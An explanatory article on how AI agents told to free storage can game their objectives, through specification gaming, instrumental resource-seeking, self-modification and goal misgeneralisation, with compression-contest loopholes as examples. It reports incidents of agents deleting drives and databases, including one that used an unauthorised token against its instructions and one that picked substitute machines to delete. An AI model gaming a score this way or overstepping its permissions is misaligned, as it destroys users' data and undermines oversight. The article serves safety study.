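# Why an AI system told to compress data or save storage might pursue other objectives

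## What can go wrong when a system is told to save space?

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands on a computer, to complete a task. An agent told to compress data or free storage may appear to succeed by doing things nobody asked for, such as deleting the data, moving it out of view, obtaining more disk space or computing power, or preventing a shutdown that would interrupt the work. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have several explanations for this behaviour, which are easy to confuse because they often predict the same act.

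Suppose an AI storage manager is in charge of a 1,000 GB disk that holds 800 GB of data, and its operator tells it to "maximise free space". The operator wants it to compress the data to about 500 GB, which would raise free space from 200 GB to about 500 GB and keep every file recoverable bit for bit, but did not mention compression or recovery in the instruction.

### The terms

A system's *objective* is the quantity it is built or told to increase or decrease. For the storage manager, this is free gigabytes. A *reward* is the number that a training process gives a system for its behaviour. If a developer trained the storage manager on thousands of practice disks and gave it one point for each gigabyte it freed, those points would be its reward. The trained system may pursue a goal that differs from both, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent and several different goals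 can produce the same high-scoring behaviour.

Free gigabytes are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the operator wants, which is a well-kept archive with room for new files. *Misspecification* is the gap between the objective as written and the result the designer wants. The gap is wide on this disk, since an empty disk scores 1,000 GB and the intended result scores 500 GB. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) trace many such gaps to the way reward functions often combine what people value for its own sake with what they value as a means to something else. In their simple example, even a slight mixture of the two leads to very poor results, judged by what people value for its own sake. Free space fits their description because hardly anyone values empty sectors as such.

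An agent engages in *specification gaming* when it scores well on the objective as written but fails to serve the objective's purpose. When the score is a training reward, this is usually called *reward hacking*. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between models that learn to exploit a faulty reward during training and models that exploit a flaw in their task after release. It adds that learning to exploit rewards in training may often cause the behavior after release.

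A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps with something else. If free space is the storage manager's final goal, permission to open a locked folder is an instrumental goal. Theorists often write a final goal as a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each possible history, and the agent tries to make that number as high as it can. A rule that counts free gigabytes at midnight tonight gives no weight to anything that happens tomorrow, but if the rule averages free gigabytes over the next ten years, whether the agent keeps running can affect the score.

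A *self-modifying system* is one whose actions can change its own code, policy or objective. The storage manager is one if its program and settings are stored on the disk it manages and it has permission to write to them.

None of these words implies feelings or wishes. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) warns against attributing human motives to machines. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends.

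### What compression can and cannot do

Lossless compression, such as zip, shortens a file in a way that lets a decompression program rebuild the original exactly. Lossy compression, common for photographs and music, rebuilds only an approximation but usually saves far more space. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest pays prizes for shrinking a 1 GB extract of Wikipedia. Its *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* points out that any lossy compressor becomes lossless if it also stores a table of its errors. Deleting a file is the extreme case of lossy compression, because it leaves no data to rebuild from.

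Every lossless compression method fails to shrink at least one string of each length. The method must give each original its own compressed version, since otherwise the decompression program could not determine which original to rebuild. But there are 2^n strings of n bits and only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 shorter strings, including the empty one. With three bits, for example, there are eight strings and only seven shorter ones.

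Larger savings are rarer still. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, shows that any fixed method shortens at most one string in 2^k by more than k bits. For a saving of more than 20 bits, that is less than one string in a million. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, makes the point by asking readers why they would not buy a program advertised as shrinking every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size.

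Zip programs work because the files people keep, unlike typical strings, contain regularities that allow a shorter description. Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and falls in between, at roughly 7,200 bits. Compression removes these regularities, so a well-compressed file looks random and compressing it again saves almost nothing. The storage manager can therefore save 300 GB losslessly, but little more. Its instruction to "maximise" sets no such limit, and it can still delete files or get new disks when compression no longer helps.

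The best possible compression of a string is the shortest program that outputs it, and the length of that program is the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes it as the length of the "ultimately compressed version of a file". The choice of programming language changes the value by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, so the choice hardly matters for long files.

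No program can compute this length for every string. If one could, a second program could measure all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds one billion bits. The second program would be short, since it would contain only the text of the first, a loop and the number one billion, and raising the billion to a trillion would add only a few bits. But it would print a string that, by definition, no program of a billion bits or fewer can print. This contradiction shows that the measuring program cannot exist. Shen presents the argument as a formal version of the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words", a phrase that itself has twelve words.

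A system can find an upper bound on the length of a file's shortest description, meaning the shortest program that prints the file. It runs every program up to about the length of the file for a limited number of steps, keeps the shortest that has printed the file, then raises the limit and repeats. The bound never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but Vitányi shows that no procedure can decide in general whether it has done so. Any given formal system of mathematics also has a ceiling on the values of n for which it can prove that "this file has no description shorter than n bits". Shen's rough estimate is that the ceiling is at most 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, for most natural choices of formal system. A storage manager told to compress its archive as far as possible can therefore never prove that it has finished, and more computing time might always find a shorter version.

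This open-endedness comes from the ideal measure, and a designer can avoid it. Grünwald recommends restricted description methods for which the shortest description is computable, although they miss some regularities. A system told to "run this compressor once on each file" can finish the task. Vitányi adds that a good compressor may already come close to the true minimum for ordinary data, which presumably hide no elaborate mathematical constructions.

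A compressed archive is useless without the program that unpacks it, and that program also takes up space. The minimum description length principle, a method for choosing among explanations of data, counts both. It selects the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) still states the principle as this sum, with a model as the hypothesis. In the storage manager's case, the model might be the common layout of a million log entries, and L(D|H) would cover the dates and values that differ from entry to entry.

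A compression score is worthless if it leaves out the model's size or counts only part of it. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest gives the example of a 1 GB "decompressor" that contains the Wikipedia extract and prints it from a zero-byte archive. According to the contest's page, if the score counted only half the model's length, the best model would again be one that stores the whole file.

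### Four routes to an unexpected objective

The most direct failure occurs when the objective, as written, counts an unwanted act as success. For example, a storage manager told to save space could meet its objective by emptying the disk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of failure goal misspecification and cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often.

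An agent may also do something that earns no score at the time because it makes a higher score more likely later. This requires no separate urge. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, compares it to buying a plane ticket, which people do because they want to be somewhere, not because they like buying tickets. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share some of these means. Bostrom calls several instrumental values "convergent" because attaining them would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His examples include self-preservation and acquiring resources. The thesis allows for exceptions, and whether it applies to a storage manager depends on the system's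 objective and situation.

A self-modifying system can change its own objective when it rewrites itself, either by mistake or because the change seems worthwhile under the old objective. Bostrom describes a case that fits the storage manager, in which an agent has a reason to discard part of its utility function because that part takes a lot of space to store and is unlikely ever to affect a decision. The storage manager might delete a rule for restoring files after a rare kind of disk failure, and the loss would become apparent only when that failure happened.

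Finally, training or selection can leave a system with a habit that nobody specified. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that fits its training cases but differs from the intended one in new cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Similarly, an AI storage manager trained on disks where the oldest folders always held worthless files might learn to delete old folders. It would do this just as competently on a disk where the oldest folder holds the company's contracts. Selection can have the same effect without reward training. If a firm tries twenty versions of an agent and keeps the one that frees the most space, it also keeps whatever habits that version has.

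Published accounts often use fewer categories. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) names reward mis-specification and goal misgeneralisation as two sources of misaligned agents, and *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) finds that the literature mainly uses the same two to explain how instrumental goals emerge. These explain why an agent might have the wrong goal, but not why an agent with the intended goal might take an unwelcome step to reach it, so it helps to consider unwelcome means separately from a faulty score.

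### One act by any of the routes

Suppose that the storage manager has access to a company account and rents a second disk of 1,000 GB.

Renting the disk may have raised the system's score directly. If the operator measures total free space on all attached disks, the figure jumps from 200 GB to 1,200 GB, more than twice what the intended compression would give. If the operator scores only the size of the archive, an empty disk adds nothing to the score, but the system could still rent one to make the archive smaller, because a thorough compressor might need 300 GB of working space and the old disk has only 200 GB free.

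The agent could also make the same purchase if its original settings said "use only the disk provided" and it dropped that line while shortening them. Or the purchase may be a habit from training. If the agent finished more jobs and collected more reward on practice runs with a larger disk, training would have reinforced the steps that led to a larger disk. Arbital describes this possibility for computing power, which a system might come to seek either because it understands that programs achieve more with it or because developers once added some and the behaviour that went with it was rewarded.

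The purchase record is identical in all four cases. To tell them apart, someone has to change the circumstances and see whether the agent still buys, or examine its code and training.

| How the purchase came about | Evidence that would point to it | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The score rewards it | The agent stops buying when new disks no longer count as free space | Correct the score, and test that files are recoverable |
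| It is a means to the score | The agent buys only when a job is short of working space | Limit or charge for outside resources, or set a target at which the job ends |
| A rewrite changed the objective | The earlier version, run on the same job, does not buy | Protect the settings from the agent, and restore the old version |
| Training or selection left a habit | The agent buys even when a disk neither counts nor helps | Vary the training cases and retrain |

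A remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. Correcting the score does not change the agent's need for working space, and a new instruction may have little effect on a habit. Causes can also combine, as when a faulty training reward leaves a habit that persists after training. Evidence of an agent's *propensity*, or what it tends to do, has to come from a test that leaves it a real choice. A test in which an engineer orders the agent to rent a disk by any means available instead measures its *capability*, or what it is able to do when pushed.

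## How can a compression score improve while the data are lost or moved?

The storage manager can go wrong by doing what its score rewards. The table shows four things it could do with its 1,000 GB disk and 800 GB of data, and how each scores under "maximise free space" and under the similar-sounding "minimise bytes used".

| Action | Free space (higher is better) | Bytes used (lower is better) | Can the operator still open the files? |
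|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 GB | 800 GB | Yes |
| Compress the files losslessly | 500 GB | 500 GB | Yes |
| Delete everything | 1,000 GB | 0 GB | No |
| Attach a 5,000 GB volume and leave the disk untouched | 5,200 GB | 800 GB | Yes |

If an agent is told to "maximise free space", attaching a new volume scores more than ten times as high as the compression the operator wanted, even though no file gets smaller. Deleting files stops raising the score once the disk is empty, but each new volume adds another 5,000 GB, so the score keeps rising as long as the agent can obtain storage.

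Adding the new volume does not improve the score under "minimise bytes used", because an empty volume holds no bytes, but deletion still gets a perfect score of zero. If the operator measures only the original disk, the agent can also reach zero by moving the whole archive to an unmeasured volume. Scoring the percentage of free space does not solve the problem either, because compressing the data then scores 50%, adding the new volume about 87% and deleting the data 100%.

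A system can therefore acquire storage without any plan for using it. A simple program that tried each available action and kept the one that increased free space the most would attach the volume.

### BARF and the 5,000-dollar challenge

Organisers of compression contests know well that a score can improve while the data are lost or moved. In 2003 Matt Mahoney, who maintains several compression benchmarks, released a joke program called BARF. It shrank each of the 14 files in the Calgary corpus, a well-known test set for compressors, to a single byte. It could also reduce any other file to zero bytes if the user ran it enough times, and it restored every file correctly.

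BARF achieved the Calgary result because its program already contained the 14 files. When the input matches one of them, BARF writes a single byte giving that file's number. To decompress, it looks up the number and outputs its own copy. This reduces the corpus from 3,141,622 bytes to 14, but the program takes up about 1 MB.

With any other file, BARF tries an ordinary compression method. If the result is no smaller, it removes the file's first byte and records that byte's value by adding a four-character ending to the file name. Each of the 256 possible values has its own ending, from ".x0a" for 0 to ".x9v" for 255. Running BARF repeatedly removes more bytes and adds more endings, until the file is empty and its name is very long. To decompress, BARF works through the endings from last to first and puts the bytes back.

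A counting argument shows that no lossless method can shrink every file. Mahoney joked that the argument does not apply to a program that chooses among 257 methods, but the choice is itself information. Picking one of 256 filename endings conveys 8 bits, as many as the byte that BARF removed. BARF does badly on files it does not already contain. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks 215 programs by the size of a compressed 1 GB extract of Wikipedia plus the size of the decompression program. BARF comes second to last, at 759 MB after two passes.

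Two years before BARF, an entrant in another contest hid information in the boundaries between files. Toohey (2025), in *Coding challenge goes wrong*, recounts how Mike Goldman offered $5,000 to anyone who paid a $100 entry fee and could compress a file of random data. The entrant could choose the file's size. Goldman seemed unlikely to lose. Fewer than 0.4% of strings can shrink by even one byte, according to Mahoney's online book *Data Compression Explained*, and an entrant also had to save enough to cover the decompression program's size.

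In March 2001 Goldman agreed to let an entrant, Patrick Craig, submit several compressed files instead of one. Craig asked for a file of 3,145,728 bytes, cut it into pieces and left out one character at each cut. His 156-byte decompressor joined the pieces and put the character back at each join. The pieces totaled 3,145,528 bytes, so with the decompressor they were 44 bytes smaller than the original file. Toohey counts 219 pieces, which would mean 218 joins, but the byte totals imply that Craig removed only 200 characters, so the exact number is uncertain.

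A file system records where each file ends but does not count that record in the file's stated size. Craig's pieces averaged roughly 15,700 bytes, and writing down a length of about that size takes about 14 bits, while leaving out a character saves only 8. Goldman refused to pay, arguing that Craig had merely moved data to another part of the file system. Craig replied that the challenge only required him to recreate the original from files with a smaller total size, but he eventually withdrew his claim.

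In both cases, information moved from the part that the score counted into the program, a file name or a list of file lengths. A storage manager does the same when it moves its archive to an unmeasured volume. A test that restores every file would catch deletion, but BARF and Craig's program would pass it. To catch them, an organiser also has to count the size of everything used to restore the files.

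### How the Hutter Prize closes the gaps

One remedy is to count data hidden outside the files' contents. When Mahoney took over a long-running contest to compress the Calgary corpus, the rules for entries with several files added the length of each file name and 4 bytes per file to the total. Under that rule, Craig's 200 pieces would have added at least 800 bytes, far more than the 44 he saved. BARF's file endings would add four bytes for every byte removed. Mahoney's *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* also requires that renaming a compressed file leave its decompressed contents unchanged.

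The Hutter Prize, the contest to compress 1 GB of Wikipedia, has fuller rules that close several gaps. In the standard form of entry, a contestant submits a compressor that produces a self-extracting archive, a single program that recreates the text when run.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The compressor and the self-extracting archive both count towards the size | Storing the text in the program, as BARF did |
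| The archive runs with no input, and any necessary command-line options add to the size | Hiding information in file names, settings or the boundaries between files |
| The output must match the original exactly | Deleting or approximating part of the text |
| Programs may not read other files, dictionaries or the network | Moving the text somewhere else and fetching it back |
| Each program has at most 10 GB of memory, 100 GB of temporary disk space and about 50 hours on a test laptop, with no graphics processor | Using unlimited computing power to save a few more bytes, or submitting an entry that the organisers cannot check |

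The resource limits apply to the submitted programs, so contestants can use as much computing power as they like beforehand. For example, *cmix-obias* includes a small correction model that was trained in advance. The model's weights, the numbers it learned, take up 23,002 bytes. This does not break the size rule, because the weights count towards the total.

A score can also improve when data are moved somewhere it doesn't count as size. The Hutter Prize FAQ discusses statistical scores that count the parameters in a model but not the digits in each one. A single parameter with enough digits could encode the entire Wikipedia extract, and the Akaike information criterion, a common score of this kind, would still count it as one parameter.

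Even these rules leave some cases to human judgment. The organisers allow at least 30 days for public comment, pay only if an entry is in the spirit of the contest, and give the final decision to Marcus Hutter, the researcher who funds the prize. An AI storage manager acting on a numerical score gets no such review unless its operator adds one.

Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll hold the current record, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page. In September 2024, their program fx2-cmix reduced the text to 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of its original size. The next winner must get below 109,685,197 bytes. On Mahoney's benchmark, which has no limits on time or memory, two programs rank above theirs, nncp at 107,261,318 bytes and cmix at 108,244,767. According to his table, cmix uses about 31 GB of memory, three times what the prize allows.

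Rules that stop cheating can also exclude useful methods. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, praises the size rule for making memorisation pointless but argues that it shuts out the large models behind recent progress in AI. A model that is 1 TB larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text would have to compress about 800 TB of text to offset its extra size, and the contest has only 1 GB. The essay proposes a fixed limit on computing power and scoring models on Wikipedia edits made after the models are entered, so that contestants could not store the answers in advance.

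Hutter's FAQ offers a partial answer. A large network can start untrained and learn from the text as it decompresses it, so the archive needs to include the short training program but not the finished weights. Large networks have achieved excellent compression this way, but according to the FAQ they are too slow for the current contest. The time limit and the ban on graphics processors therefore cause much of the exclusion that the essay attributes to the size rule. The essay's proposal would also avoid a problem with secret test sets, since organisers can never be certain that nobody has leaked them.

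The Hutter Prize hopes to encourage intelligence and uses byte count as a proxy for it. The rules make the count hard to falsify, but a winning entry might still reveal little about intelligence. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, notes that compressors often exploit Wikipedia's formatting and conventions, and that nobody knows how much of the winners' compression comes from grammar, meaning or layout. He suspects that recent entries are overfitted, or tuned so closely to this one file that they would do worse on others. The rules explicitly allow such tuning.

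### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it to control something. This became known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, and all four can affect the storage manager.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so choosing the highest score partly selects for the difference between the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Similarly, if a firm compares twenty archives and rewards whoever manages the one with the most free space, the winner may have had less data to store.

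Extremal Goodhart occurs when the agent pushes the proxy beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Better compression can free up to roughly 500 GB on the original disk. To free more, the agent has to remove data from the disk. *Embedded Agency* considers this harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more capable. For example, tests of a weak compressor that never freed more than 400 GB would not reveal the problem.

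In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the proxy doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, well-run archives may have plenty of free space because their managers remove duplicates, but attaching an empty volume increases free space without removing any duplicates.

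In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the proxy, as Craig did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says this was unlikely in its own models because they were too weak, but warns that its results might not hold for more capable ones.

Goodhart's law does not always apply. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes earlier mathematical work in which the outcome depends on how often the goal, and the gap between goal and proxy, take extreme values. Free space is a poor proxy by that standard, because the benefit of lossless compression stops at around 300 GB, while the error from counting new volumes can grow without limit.

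### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy could ever make the true result worse. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) the average it earns under the true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

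J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite order. Free space, as a proxy, meets this definition if π compresses the files and π′ deletes them.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because raising the proxy score can never lower the total value to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the two rooms. Leaving something out of a score is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when from the score alone.

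Their main result is that almost every proxy is hackable if an agent may use any policy, including one that chooses actions at random. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and cases where one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

A numerical example shows why random choices matter. Suppose the storage manager has only three lossless options, and the operator values each of them as follows:

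| Option | Free space | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 GB | 0 |
| Light compression | 400 GB | 9 |
| Heavy compression, which makes files slow to open | 500 GB | 10 |

Ranking these options by free space gives the same order as ranking them by their value to the operator. But an agent that chooses heavy compression 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing averages 440 GB of free space and a value of 8. That is more free space than light compression gives, but less value, so the proxy is hackable. This happens because light compression is two thirds of the way from the worst option to the best in free space, but nine tenths of the way in value. An agent can exploit any such difference, however small, by choosing randomly between options.

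The theorem assumes a fixed environment with a finite number of states and actions, in which the agent can reach every state and rewards add up over time, possibly with less weight on later ones. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that score well on the proxy, but it may not hold if the agent is limited to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that every such list allows at least one unhackable pair of rewards beyond the obvious cases. In the example, free space would be a safe proxy if the agent had to pick one of the three options outright.

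The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny or no realistic training process would ever find that reversal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone does not determine whether an agent's final policy causes any harm, let alone catastrophic harm.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes a less demanding condition, that the proxy and the true reward correlate under some ordinary "base" policy. It proves that an agent can improve the true reward by at least a certain amount if it maximises the proxy minus a penalty for straying from the situations and actions typical of that policy. For the storage manager, the base policy might be the habits of competent human administrators, who free space by compressing files and almost never by wiping a disk. Wiping the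 disk would then incur a penalty even though it raises the score.

### Disallowed entries in a 2026 contest

In 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest similar to the Hutter Prize but designed for neural networks. Entrants had ten minutes on eight powerful graphics processors to train a language model that, together with its code, fitted into 16 MB. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text it had not trained on. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, most of them from people who used AI coding agents.

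The rules closed some familiar loopholes. According to *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a model could not use the network during the test, and any training data it used then had to fit within the 16 MB. The same page warned about tokenizers, which split text into the units a model predicts. If a tokenizer's byte count for each unit is too high, the same number of bits is divided by more bytes, so the score improves even though the model has not.

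Some entries broke the rules anyway, and others led the organisers to clarify what they would accept. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio describes scoring 0.9642 bits per byte using an n-gram cache, a table of which units tend to follow which short sequences. OpenAI's simple baseline scored 1.22. On 27 March the organisers retroactively banned such caches, which invalidated his result. He had submitted the entry before the ban, so he was not necessarily trying to cheat.

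OpenAI also found that when invalid submissions scored unusually well, other participants' agents sometimes copied them and developed the idea further. This is better evidence of how a loophole spreads than of what the agents intended, because people were directing the agents, and an agent that builds on the best-scoring public submission will copy a loophole whether or not it recognises one. OpenAI also does not give the number of invalid entries. It received hundreds of submissions on some days, too many for staff to inspect each one by hand, so it built an AI tool to flag suspicious entries for human review.

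## What have real agents done when asked to free space or shorten their own memory?

AI agents have destroyed data several times while clearing a cache, tidying a computer or doing other maintenance. In most of the published cases, the agent seems to have made a mistake or misunderstood what it was allowed to do, and none shows an agent trying to gain storage or computing power. The evidence is limited because it comes mainly from users' posts on social media, and nobody knows how many similar jobs ended without data loss.

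### Clean-up jobs that destroyed data

In late 2025, a developer known as Tassos M was using Google Antigravity, a programming tool with a built-in AI agent, to write an app that sorts photographs by rating. He needed to restart a server, and Windows Central reports that he asked the agent to delete the server's cache first. A cache holds temporary copies of data that a program can usually recreate, so deleting it should have been harmless.

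According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent ran the command `rmdir /s /q d:\`. On Windows, `rmdir` deletes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. The agent should have ended the command with the path of the cache folder, but it gave the top level of the D: drive instead. Tassos lost the drive's contents, and his attempts to recover them largely failed.

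When Tassos asked whether he had ever given permission for this, the agent replied that he had not, and that its command appeared to have targeted the root of the drive by mistake. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, other users criticised him for running Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking first. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, because the model writes it afterwards and can produce a plausible story whether or not it is true. Here, though, the command itself points to an error, because the project folder was apparently on the same drive and the agent wiped out the work it was helping with.

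*CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a similar loss on 21 July 2026, when Antigravity allegedly wiped a user's C: drive during routine data processing. This is one user's unverified account.

Also in July 2026, several people reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, had deleted their files while they were using it in Codex, the company's coding agent. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac. Vaughan (2026) says in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that this happened during a clean-up task.

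Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". Most commonly, he said, the model tried to make $HOME refer to a temporary folder and then deleted the real $HOME by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). $HOME is a name that computers use for the location of a user's personal folder. The mistake could happen, for example, if the model redefined $HOME in one command and deleted the folder in another where the new definition did not apply. The deletion command would look correct but would delete the user's own files.

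Sottiaux added that users had typically given the agent full access to their computer and turned off both the automatic review of its actions and the sandbox, which limits the files its commands can change. Vaughan likewise found no reported deletions with the sandbox on. According to 0dev, OpenAI responded by instructing Codex not to reuse such system names, adding checks for risky deletion commands and training the model further against destructive behaviour.

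This explanation does not clearly cover the case of Bruno Lemos, a software developer. *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that he said Sol had deleted his entire production database, the live one that a service depends on. According to Vaughan, the agent had decided on its own to run "destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a system work together, and some erase a database first so that every test starts from the same state. The published accounts do not establish whether the agent mistook the live database for a test copy or knew it was live and acted without permission.

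### Deletion as a way to finish the task

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that some login credentials did not match. The agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

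It tried to fix the mismatch by using an access token it had found to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume turned out to hold the production data and the recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand but eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. The article also warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account.

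The founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on the systems around the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* lists his complaints that Railway allowed a single request to erase a volume without confirmation, kept the backups on that same volume, and issued tokens with broad permissions. These design choices explain why the loss was so large, but not why the agent chose deletion as a repair.

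OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a case from the company's own offices. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, simulated computers that run on a shared server. Sol could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking. It then shut down programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

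The agent deliberately chose substitutes. OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour, across coding work in general, to eagerness to finish and a habit of treating actions as permitted unless they are clearly and explicitly prohibited. If an operator asked the storage manager to delete three old backup folders and it could not find them, the same habit might lead it to delete three other folders. Free space would rise by about the expected amount, so an operator who checked only that figure would think the job had gone well.

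### Did any of these agents game a score or seek resources?

None of these users asked for as much free space as possible, which deleting everything would have achieved. Tassos wanted a server to restart, and PocketOS wanted a routine task done. Wiping the drive or the database made those results harder to reach, so it is unlikely that the agents were gaming their instructions.

A faulty training reward could still have contributed. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks and rarely penalises it for overstepping, the agent may learn to continue when it should ask. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible for its overreach, and saw stronger effects when the instructions emphasised persistence. But OpenAI has not published an experiment tracing any of these deletions to a particular reward.

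Of these cases, the PocketOS deletion is the closest to an instrumental goal. The agent reportedly deleted the volume because it expected this to remove an obstacle, and it used a token that nobody had given it for that purpose. This was ordinary means-end reasoning about one broken login. It is not an example of instrumental convergence, because deleting a customer database does not help with most goals.

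An accidental deletion is therefore no evidence that an agent seeks resources. Erasing a disk frees space, but none of the accounts describes an agent that then used the space or tried to keep it. The accounts are not good evidence against resource-seeking either, because extra storage would have helped little with the agents' tasks. Researchers have to test for it separately, with tasks in which an agent would benefit from taking resources or avoiding a shutdown.

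### How developers measure data destruction

OpenAI began publishing scores for this problem in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). The card warns that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can lead to dangerous commands. For example, `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking, and `git clean -xfd` deletes every file that version control is not tracking, even if it is the only copy.

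OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes a user had made during a task. An agent may treat an unfamiliar edit as an error and undo it. To train against this, OpenAI had a second model play the user and make conflicting edits during practice tasks, and rewarded the agent for leaving those edits in place. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to the product telling the agent to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

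The main test measures whether an agent preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions while it does a coding task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes at the end of a long job and leave the user's work alone. The table combines these results with those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

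| Model | Main test: avoids destructive actions | Clean-up test: perfect reversion | Clean-up test: user's work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
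| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did well on the main test but scored only 0.08 for preserving the user's work during clean-up. A model that rarely destroys data while writing code can therefore still be unsafe when the task itself calls for deletion. To clean up properly, an agent has to remember which changes it made over a long job, and a general reluctance to delete does not help it remember. Later models improved a great deal after OpenAI trained them on this kind of task, but even GPT-5.5 scored only 0.57. OpenAI chose difficult cases for the clean-up test, so the failure rate in everyday use is probably lower.

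The scores for GPT-5.6 are not comparable with those in the table because OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, then dropped the instructions for GPT-5.6. In the new comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, and the smaller models Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73.

OpenAI also reported how often a model both avoided overwriting data and completed the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol each scored 0.44 on this measure, about half their scores for avoidance alone. The combined measure matters because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score for avoidance.

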